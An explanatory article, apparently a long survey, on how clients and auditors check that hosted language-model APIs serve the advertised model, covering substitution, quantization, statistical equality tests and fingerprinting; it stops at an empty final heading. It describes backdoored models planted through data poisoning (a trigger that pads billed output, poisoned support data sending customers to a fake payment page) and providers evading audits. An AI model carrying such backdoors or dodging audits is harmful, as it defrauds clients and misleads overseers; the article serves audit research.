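# Checking What a Hosted Language Model Computes, and Auditing Fine-Tuned Models Without Their Weights

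## What the client of a hosted model can and cannot see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people and firms use one through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in text over the internet and sends text back. The *provider* runs the model and the *client* pays for it. The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set in training and define the model, stay on the provider's machines. Providers of proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini keep the weights secret. The client therefore cannot observe the computation it pays for. An *auditor*, either the client itself or a third party, tries to verify *computational integrity*, which means that the agreed model, working on the agreed input, produced the result the client received.

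### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a shop uses a hosted model to answer its customers, and the model has so far written "Your refund will arrive within five". The shop is the client. It sent the conversation, the name of a model and a few settings in its request, so it knows all of these. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such interface, lists more than thirty fields that a request can contain.

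*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the provider's work into four stages. The provider first parses the request. It then assembles the full prompt by joining the client's text to the conversation history and any instructions the provider adds. Next, it splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Finally, it runs the model to generate the answer one token at a time. The client sees none of the intermediate products, though they can matter a good deal. In one demonstration in the paper, a single hidden instruction made the billable output more than thirteen times longer while the answer stayed useful.

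To generate a token, the provider runs a *forward pass*. The numbers for the prompt go through the model's layers, and each layer combines them with its weights. The intermediate results are called *activations*. The last layer yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Suppose the only possible tokens after "within five" are "business" with a score of 3, "working" with 2 and "days" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the most likely token appears more often. The provider draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text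 and repeats until the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

The client normally receives only the finished text and a token count. Some APIs also return *log probabilities* (logprobs), the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. For "business" at T = 1, the logprob would be about −0.35. OpenAI's API can return up to twenty candidate tokens per position, each with its logprob.

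The client sees less of the output when a model reasons before it answers, because the model first writes a long intermediate text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client gets the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning, but pays for every token of the answer and the full reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that the hidden tokens often made up more than 90 percent of those billed.

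A client also cannot tell what ran by sending the same request twice. Sampling is random, and even without it, rounding and the order of operations on the hardware cause small differences between runs of the same computation (*nondeterminism*). OpenAI offered a "seed" setting for repeatable sampling but never guaranteed identical results, and has since deprecated it. With some models, the client cannot control the sampling. For example, OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

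### How a provider can alter a model

*Quantization* means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 70 at one byte, so the provider needs less hardware to serve it, but the outputs change slightly. Selling the quantized version under the full model's name is a form of *model substitution*, which means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name.

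*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, usually a small set of sample questions and answers that teach it a task or a tone. A saved set of weights is a *checkpoint*. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA learns a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, compared with the 16.8 million in W.

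A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. One way to plant a backdoor is *data poisoning*, placing harmful examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

Chen and colleagues built a backdoor of this sort to show how a provider could pad its bills. They left some ordinary question-and-answer pairs unchanged. In the rest, they attached a fixed trigger to each question and put a long template before the correct answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture, so the model learned to answer normally without the trigger and at length with it. The provider attaches the trigger to any request whose answer it wants to lengthen, so the client never sees the trigger. This attack and four others that needed no retraining each raised the mean length of answers more than tenfold on all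 four models tested, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. A client who checks whether the answers are right would notice very little apart from their length.

### Four promises, and a fifth that nobody made

Suppose a firm sends 10,000 support dialogues to a provider, which fine-tunes a proprietary model on them. The provider keeps the weights and gives the firm only an *endpoint*, an address to which the firm can send questions. The firm tries a few dozen questions, and the answers sound right.

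OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. Existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, but their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The software vendor Tessl reports that Google's Vertex AI still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini and that Amazon Bedrock still offers it for Claude.

If the support firm asks whether the provider did what it promised, it is asking about four separate claims:

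1. The provider started from the base model named in the contract.
2. It fine-tuned that model on the agreed 10,000 dialogues, with the agreed settings.
3. The checkpoint that came out of this training is the one behind the endpoint.
4. The answer now on the screen came from running that checkpoint on the firm's question.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, put nearly the same content into two definitions. *Training verification* establishes that the provider's final checkpoint results from training the base model for the agreed number of steps on the given data and settings, such as the learning rate. *Inference verification* establishes that an output came from a forward pass through the verified weights on the client's input. They want both checks in one system because a provider may be honest at one stage and cheat at the other.

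Each claim on the list can fail even when those above it hold. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets one pass over 50,000. The provider used the right base model, and the result may pass rough checks, but it does worse on unusual inputs. A provider could also do all the training and then serve the plain base model, or a smaller imitation of the fine-tuned one. It could also serve the right checkpoint most of the time and return stored answers to questions that resemble earlier ones.

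Even together, the four claims do not imply that the model is free of harmful behaviour, though clients often infer this. Suppose an outside contractor compiled the 10,000 dialogues and slipped in sixty where the customer mentions a certain order code and the agent replies with a link to a fake payment page. The provider trains on exactly the data it received, serves the resulting checkpoint and computes every answer honestly. An auditor who could verify every step would find nothing wrong, yet the chatbot may well have learned to send customers to the fake page whenever that code comes up.

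Jin and colleagues' definition of training verification requires that no data poisoning took place. In their set-up, the client supplies the data and the provider is the attacker, so this condition covers examples that the provider adds or changes but not those already in the client's file.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If a provider serves a quantized checkpoint without disclosing it, the third claim is false, but the firm's customers may be no worse off.

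### Who might be at fault

A provider can cut costs by doing less computation than the client pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to do this when serving a model, including substituting a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy. When fine-tuning, the provider can skip part of the training. Savings from serving grow with the number of requests affected, so a provider has to cheat on a sizable share of requests to save much, and an auditor who samples requests at random has a fair chance of sampling an affected one.

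A malicious provider, or one malicious employee, has no such need. Jin and colleagues describe an insider who adds backdoor examples to the training set and deletes them after training, so the data left on disk looks clean. The backdoor might activate on one request in a million, which makes random sampling close to useless for detecting it.

Poisoned data can come from scraped web pages, a labelling contractor or a customer who writes strange messages to the help desk, so its supplier may never touch the provider's systems. In these cases the provider and the client are both victims, and checks on the provider's computation target the wrong party.

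An honest provider may also serve the wrong model because of a software fault, such as loading last month's adapter or sending requests to the wrong server. Cai and colleagues also mention rerouting requests to a different variant when the requested one is overloaded, which may be well meant but still gives the client a model it did not request. An honest provider will not try to recognise and evade an audit, so simple tests are more effective, and it has reason to help once a test finds a problem. Auditors have caught real services deviating from what they advertise, but a fault and a fraud can produce the same outputs, so a deviation in the text is little evidence of motive.

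### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can test depends on what it can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out terms for kinds of access that much later work has adopted. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and reading outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited internal information. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, including its training data and documentation.

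| What the auditor can obtain | Usual name | Something it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | Black-box | How often the endpoint gives each possible answer to a fixed question |
| Logprobs | Grey-box | The gap between the endpoint's logprob for a token and a trusted copy's logprob for the same token |
| Internal activations | Grey-box | How far the activations move when a suspect phrase is added to a question |
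| Weights | White-box | The full next-token distribution for any prompt, and the gradients that guide a search for triggers |
| Training records | Outside-the-box | The number of training dialogues that pair a suspect phrase with the same reply |

Papers define "white-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, "grey-box" means having the server logs and system prompts without the weights, which is different from having logprobs. It is safer to ask exactly what an auditor received than to rely on the label.

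Access to the trained model comes in tiers. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that anyone with the weights can compute the logprobs, and that logprobs contain more information than text. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well. Access to training records is separate from these tiers. The same data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the starting weights, so an auditor who has read every dialogue still cannot say how the model behaves. The weights, in turn, do not include a list of the examples that shaped them. Black-box access, the lowest tier, is especially weak for finding backdoors. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at this because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor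 has to guess which ones matter.

Most auditors have close to the lowest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to a black-box API. Even logprobs are not always available. When Cai and colleagues compared eleven API services in March 2025, seven returned logprobs in some form and four returned none. Logprobs have become harder to get with reasoning models. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that most of the GPT-5 series rejects requests for logprobs with the message that reasoning models do not support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

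The support firm has the text of the answers and perhaps some logprobs. It also has its own copy of the 10,000 dialogues, which is evidence of what it sent but not of what the provider trained on. Above all, it lacks a *reference*, something trustworthy to compare the endpoint with, because nobody outside the provider has a copy of the fine-tuned model. A client who rents a model with published weights can download them, run the same prompts and compare the outputs.

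## Comparing outputs with a copy of the weights

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and other companies sell access to these models, so a client of one of those companies can use a local copy as the reference. Sampling is random, so comparing single answers is of little use. The client has to compare two distributions of answers using only samples from each.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference answers prompt x with completion y, let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the endpoint, and let π(x) be the distribution from which the auditor picks prompts. The null hypothesis is

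H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for all x and y

The auditor rejects H₀ when the two samples differ by more than chance would explain. The *significance level* α is the highest acceptable chance of flagging a faithful endpoint, often 5 percent. The *power* is the chance of flagging an endpoint that deviates.

H₀ covers only the prompts in π, so an endpoint with a backdoor passes if no test prompt contains the trigger. A backdoor in the published weights would be in both the endpoint's model and the reference copy, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

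### Model Equality Testing

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible completions of 50 tokens. Two samples of a few hundred completions may not have a single one in common, and an auditor who counts exact matches learns almost nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore measure partial similarity. Their preferred measure, the *Hamming kernel*, counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

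k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The sum runs over all positions, with padding at the end of the shorter completion. The test compares only completions of the same prompt.

The auditor draws N completions from each side, with the same decoding settings, and estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)], both from P + E[k(y, y′)], both from Q − 2 E[k(y, y′)], one from each

If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive if completions from the same side resemble each other more than they resemble completions from the other side.

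Suppose a customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the auditor draws three completions each from the reference and the endpoint. The reference gives "within five days" twice and "within ten days" once. The endpoint gives "in five days", "in two weeks" and "in two days". Taking each word as a token, the three pairs of reference completions match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The three pairs of endpoint completions match in 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.67. The nine pairs with one completion from each match in eight positions in total, an average of 0.89. The estimate is 2.33 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.89 = 2.22.

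A *permutation test* shows whether 2.22 is unusually large. If both samples came from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" would be arbitrary. The auditor shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an estimate at least as large as the original, and the auditor rejects H₀ if the p-value is below α. There are ten ways to split six completions into two groups of three. The original split has the largest estimate, the next largest is 1.11, and the other eight are zero or below. The p-value is therefore 0.1, the smallest possible with ten splits, so the test can't reject H₀ at α = 0.05 even though the two sides have no opening word in common.

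With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it misses differences in how tokens are combined. An endpoint that alternates between "five days" and "two weeks" has the same frequencies as one that alternates between "five weeks" and "two days", so the MMD between them is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the changes that providers make tend to alter the frequencies.

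In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts, an average of ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in the text). Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama 3 70B every time, of Llama 3 8B 79 percent of the time, and of Llama 3.1 8B 8 percent of the time, which is barely above the false-alarm rate.

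Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass over 1,000 training examples, statistical power exceeded 50 percent, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 live endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Since 16-bit precision is common, they compared each endpoint with both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that their co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

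Some of the deviations were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. On a coding benchmark, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved 6 percent of the problems, while the local 32-bit copy solved 67 percent. But the Fireworks endpoint for the same model solved 68 percent, even though the test flagged it too. A rejection shows only that the outputs differ, so the client has to check separately whether they are worse.

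A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test to audit API resellers, cautions that a pass does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Diverting some of the requests

A provider can make detection harder by sending only a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model. The client then receives answers from a mixture:

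P_mixed(y | x) = (1 − ρ) P(y | x) + ρ P_alt(y | x)

P_alt is the distribution of the cheaper model. With the Hamming kernel, the MMD is a squared distance between two sets of token frequencies. In this *partial substitution*, diverting a share ρ of requests moves the endpoint's frequencies only a fraction ρ of the way towards the cheaper model's, so the MMD is ρ² times its value under full substitution. At ρ = 0.2, it is 4 percent of that value.

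Cai and colleagues found the corresponding loss of power in practice. They ran Model Equality Testing on mixtures of answers from 70-billion-weight Llama models and their 8-bit quantized copies. When 20 percent of the answers came from the quantized copy, power fell to about 5 percent, the rate at which the test flags an honest provider. For smaller models, power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

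A provider can also choose which requests to divert to another model. Model Equality Testing uses several completions of each prompt, and ordinary customers seldom send the same prompt repeatedly. A provider that recognises this pattern can answer the test requests with the genuine model and divert the rest. Cai and colleagues describe the same tactic for public benchmarks, whose questions a provider can store in advance.

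### One ordinary query per prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once, because repeated prompts could reveal the audit. The auditor generates 100 answers to each prompt locally instead. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the requests look like normal traffic.

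The auditor then uses the local copy again to reduce each answer to a single number. At each position, the reference model ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the auditor looks up the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 1 scores (ln 2) / 4, or about 0.17. Less predictable answers score higher. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose this one because it separated models best.

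The endpoint's answer then gets a place among the m local answers to the same prompt:

r = (number of local scores below it + U × number of local scores equal to it) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's, 10 score the same and U is 0.5, then r = 0.35.

If the endpoint is faithful, its answer is one more draw from the distribution that produced the local answers. It is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so r is uniform between 0 and 1, apart from a small error because the auditor has only 100 local answers. This holds however predictable a prompt's answers are, so the auditor can pool the values of r from many prompts.

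The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the pooled values are from uniform. With n values in increasing order r₍₁₎, …, r₍ₙ₎, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For four evenly spread values, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. For 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.61, because the endpoint's answers consistently rank among the least predictable ones. Uniform values do not prove that the models are identical, since two models can write different text with the same distribution of scores.

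Zhu and colleagues ran their test and the MMD test on 100 API answers each and averaged each test's power over all diversion rates from 0 to 1. A test that flagged 5 percent of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Quantized model | Rank test, 4-bit | MMD test, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | MMD test, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
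| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test detects 4-bit quantization fairly often, but neither test detects 8-bit quantization of Mistral or Gemma. Larger changes are easier to find. When Zhu and colleagues added a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the client's text) that told the model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. The rank test also had higher power than the MMD test when they replaced the model with a different one.

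The fine-tuning experiments used LoRA adapters trained on 500 examples, either harmful questions with answers or ordinary instructions. In both cases, the rank test detected a change within the first pass over the data. Because harmless changes can also trigger the test, a positive result doesn't show that the change was harmful.

On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96 percent of trials with Nebius and 99 percent with Novita. On Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B in every trial, but the rank test flagged it in 19 percent. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and invalidated the MMD test's Hamming comparison. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials.

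Zhu and colleagues have not tried the method against a provider that knows how it works. They suggest that such a provider might evade it by using the genuine model for the prompts most likely to produce unusual scores.

### Simpler checks and log probabilities

Cai and colleagues also tried statistically simpler methods. In one, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the outputs of two models apart. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each of four models and from their quantized versions. Accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. In earlier work, the same set-up reached about 98 percent for unrelated models and about 80 percent for large and small models of one series, so the method can detect crude substitutions but not quantization.

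Asking the model what it is works even less well. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of their answers about size or quantization were right. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models usually gave a different name when a one-line system prompt identified them as Meta's LLaMA.

Benchmark scores barely changed under quantization. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent in its original form and 77.8 percent in an 8-bit version. A client could hardly attribute a gap this small to a substitution, especially if the provider does not disclose the temperature.

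Cai and colleagues changed their assessment of logprobs between versions of their paper. In the preprint, they call logprobs the strongest software method, sensitive enough to reveal quantization when the auditor has a reference, but "not sufficiently accurate". In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they write that nondeterminism in production defeats methods based on logprobs.

The preprint's experiment gives some support to the harsher verdict. Cai and colleagues ran one model with different serving software and on two kinds of GPU, always choosing the most likely token, and plotted the logprobs of the first 20 tokens. The values differed between set-ups although the weights were the same. However, the plots show only sample answers, and the preprint doesn't report the detection and false alarm rates for logprobs that would settle the matter. A different model would probably still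 be detectable, but the small shift from 8-bit quantization could be hard to distinguish from the differences between honest set-ups. Cai and colleagues propose trusted hardware as the more reliable remedy in both versions.

### Honest providers that look dishonest

Exact comparison of text fails for the same reason. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, again taking the most likely token at every step, and none of the answers exactly matched those of a local copy.

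Providers also make deliberate choices that change the output distribution without changing the model. They may set a default temperature, truncate the distribution to exclude very unlikely tokens, penalize tokens that have already appeared, or add a default system prompt. They often don't document these choices.

The tests are very sensitive to decoding settings and prompt formatting. When Gao and colleagues changed only the temperature, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, their test flagged the model at least 97 percent of the time. They also had to match the hidden formatting around each prompt. The standard Llama 3.1 template inserts the current date, but token counts from the APIs showed that the providers were still using the older Llama 3 template, so Gao and colleagues switched their reference to it. Zhu and colleagues consider sensitivity to decoding settings an advantage when clients choose the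 settings, because those clients want to know if the provider ignores them. But it causes false alarms for a client who only wants to know which model is running.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) respond in *API-TAIL* by using a *composite* null hypothesis instead, one that covers many distributions at once. An endpoint counts as honest if the claimed model could have produced the endpoint's answers under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which differ in temperature, truncation, penalties, system prompt and numerical precision.

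The method, also called API-TAIL, relies on the fact that partial substitution affects only some of the answers in a batch. Most stay as they were, but a few are ones the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. A new temperature or system prompt instead makes the whole batch somewhat more or less predictable.

For each answer, the auditor runs the claimed model locally and computes the *surprisal* of every token, sₜ = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token at temperature T. The auditor also computes the surprisal to be expected at that position, Hₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The score of the answer is

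z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

In the earlier example, where "business", "working" and "days" had probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the expected surprisal is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.67. "Days" has a surprisal of 3.35, so an answer of just that token would have a z of about 4.

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores sum as close to zero as possible, which corrects for most of the effect of the provider's settings. At that temperature, the auditor counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor simulates audits of an honest provider under each configuration in the pool, finds the 95th percentile of the counts for each configuration, and uses the highest. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. If the provider diverts 10 percent of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from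 the substitute, and the audit detects the substitution only if enough of them score above 3 to push the total count past 7.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers through OpenRouter. They measured false alarms on 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and showed no sign of unusual settings. The highest rate for any endpoint was 6.9 percent. To measure power, they mixed answers from cheaper models into answers they had generated locally with the claimed model. The table gives the power at 200 requests against one close relative of each claimed model. "Short" answers have up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and "long" ones up to 400 at the provider's default settings.

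| Claimed model and answers | Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Median power at 10 percent diversion was 0.99 across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

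Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank test and Model Equality Testing to the same pool of honest configurations. On short answers, neither test detected 10 percent diversion to the two substitutes in the table at all. The adaptations were their own, and neither test was designed for such a broad null hypothesis, but the result is plausible. Both tests compare whole distributions, which a 10 percent diversion changes only slightly, and a threshold high enough to tolerate every honest temperature hides that change.

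The method failed badly in one case, when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, and the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. Power never exceeded 7 percent, even with 25 percent of requests diverted and 400 answers to examine. The same model was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so detection depended on how the substitute was served as well as on which model it was.

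False alarms also return when the pool is incomplete. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalty settings from it, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of short-answer audits. Another provider documents that it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that provider's endpoint in 79 percent of short-answer audits and 99 percent of long-answer audits, although the pool contained a default system prompt.

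Choosing the pool also means deciding which versions of the model a provider can honestly serve. Mei and colleagues include versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so API-TAIL is designed to tolerate quantization that a client who paid for full precision would consider substitution. That client would have to remove those versions and recalibrate, and the results for 8-bit models suggest that the remaining signal would be weak.

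## Comparing outputs when no copy of the weights exists

Clients cannot run GPT-5 or Gemini on their own machines, so an auditor of these models has to use other API answers as the reference. A client who buys the model through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's API. A client who buys directly from the developer can only compare current answers with earlier ones. The same is true of a firm with a private fine-tuned model, because only one endpoint serves it.

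Such references support weaker conclusions than a local copy. Agreement with the developer's API shows that two endpoints behave alike on the prompts tested, and agreement with last month's answers shows that the auditor has found no change since then. Neither result shows that the model was the right one to begin with. If the developer was already serving a quantized model when the auditor recorded the reference, later tests would only confirm that the quantized model is still there.

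### How a fingerprint works

Model Equality Testing can compare two endpoints, but it also flags a difference when only the temperature or system prompt has changed, which a reseller may do for harmless reasons. A *fingerprint* is a summary of a model's answers that stays roughly the same under different settings but differs between models.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for queries that any two models answer very differently, but that a single model answers similarly under different temperatures and system prompts. Questions about the model itself often meet both criteria. For example, models asked about the size of their training set often make up a figure, which differs from model to model.

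The LLMmap tool sends eight queries to the hosted model. Software converts each query and its answer into 2,048 numbers that represent their content, and a neural network condenses the eight results into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. The auditor compares this fingerprint with those of known models and takes the nearest as the match. One of them will always be nearest, even if the database lacks the model that is actually running. A simpler version, which only has to choose among 42 known models, was right more than 95 percent of the time.

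### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* applied LLMmap to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models, including in countries where the developers do not sell it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was written.

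They audited three of the services in depth in late 2025, testing eight models on each. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint check because the nearest match was a different model. One reseller charged 9 percent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

How much the 11 failures prove depends on how often LLMmap is wrong. The researchers tested it on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not, and found false alarms in 3 percent of trials. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm in 24 tests. But other teams got worse results. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms for 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and at that rate we would expect seven or eight in 24. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify the parent model of each of 22 suspect models, and LLMmap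 ranked the right parent first for only five.

Some of the individual matches also look doubtful. One reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, but that substitution would cost the reseller money. Two resellers' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which a model with only nine billion weights could hardly do. The researchers write that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and note that a model trained to closely imitate another could pass both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing.

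The accuracy tests are stronger evidence that clients were not getting what they paid for. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's API and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all three. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The fingerprint would still match in that case, because LLMmap identifies the model but reveals little about how well the provider runs it.

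### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues base their own fingerprint on obscure facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, so those questions do little to tell models apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The fingerprint uses questions between these extremes, at the *knowledge boundary*, where a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one because the test measures only agreement with the reference.

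To build the fingerprint, the auditor asks the developer's endpoint to propose facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and chromosome counts. For GPT-5.4, one question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126 °C. The auditor asks each question several times under varied settings and keeps it only if the answers agree. For most models, the auditor also discards questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

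Even the genuine model will sometimes contradict its stored answers. The auditor therefore puts all the questions to the developer's endpoint once more, counts the mismatches and calculates p₀, a 99 percent upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate. The audit itself sends the questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of its n usable answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is

p = Pr(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

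and the auditor flags the endpoint if p is below 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 questions and a mismatch rate of 1.3 percent, or three answers. That gives a p₀ of about 4.4 percent, and an endpoint that claims to serve this model fails if 16 or more of its 224 answers differ.

Fang and colleagues tested knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) on every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions they call economically relevant, meaning that the substitute is cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms when they compared each endpoint with itself, but 16 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of, say, 10 percent. In September 2026, they built new fingerprints for 28 endpoints, including GPT-6 Astra, and again had no false alarms. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the cost of building the fingerprint.

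Resellers often give a model their own instructions, so Fang and colleagues also compared methods under six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and added documents.

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest trials | Substitutions detected, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |

These are the inventors' own comparisons, and they had to adapt the rival methods to the task.

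KBF is this stable because it is insensitive to small changes. It flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantized versions of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so a client who paid for full precision could not use it to check that they received it. Partial substitution is also harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method caught a reseller 95 percent of the time only once the reseller diverted 15 to 34 percent of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55 percent to a comparable one. The auditor can generate fresh questions and reword them to make it harder for a reseller to recognise them and forward them to the genuine model.

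On six real reselling platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Six of the seven were advertised as serving Claude models. Fang and colleagues do not claim to know why the flagged endpoints differed from the reference.

The developer's endpoint can change over time. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 of the original endpoints after six months, GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent, so the official endpoint failed a check against its own earlier fingerprint. An honest reseller would probably have failed too, and an auditor with only the old fingerprint would have blamed the reseller.

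### Tracking an endpoint with log probabilities

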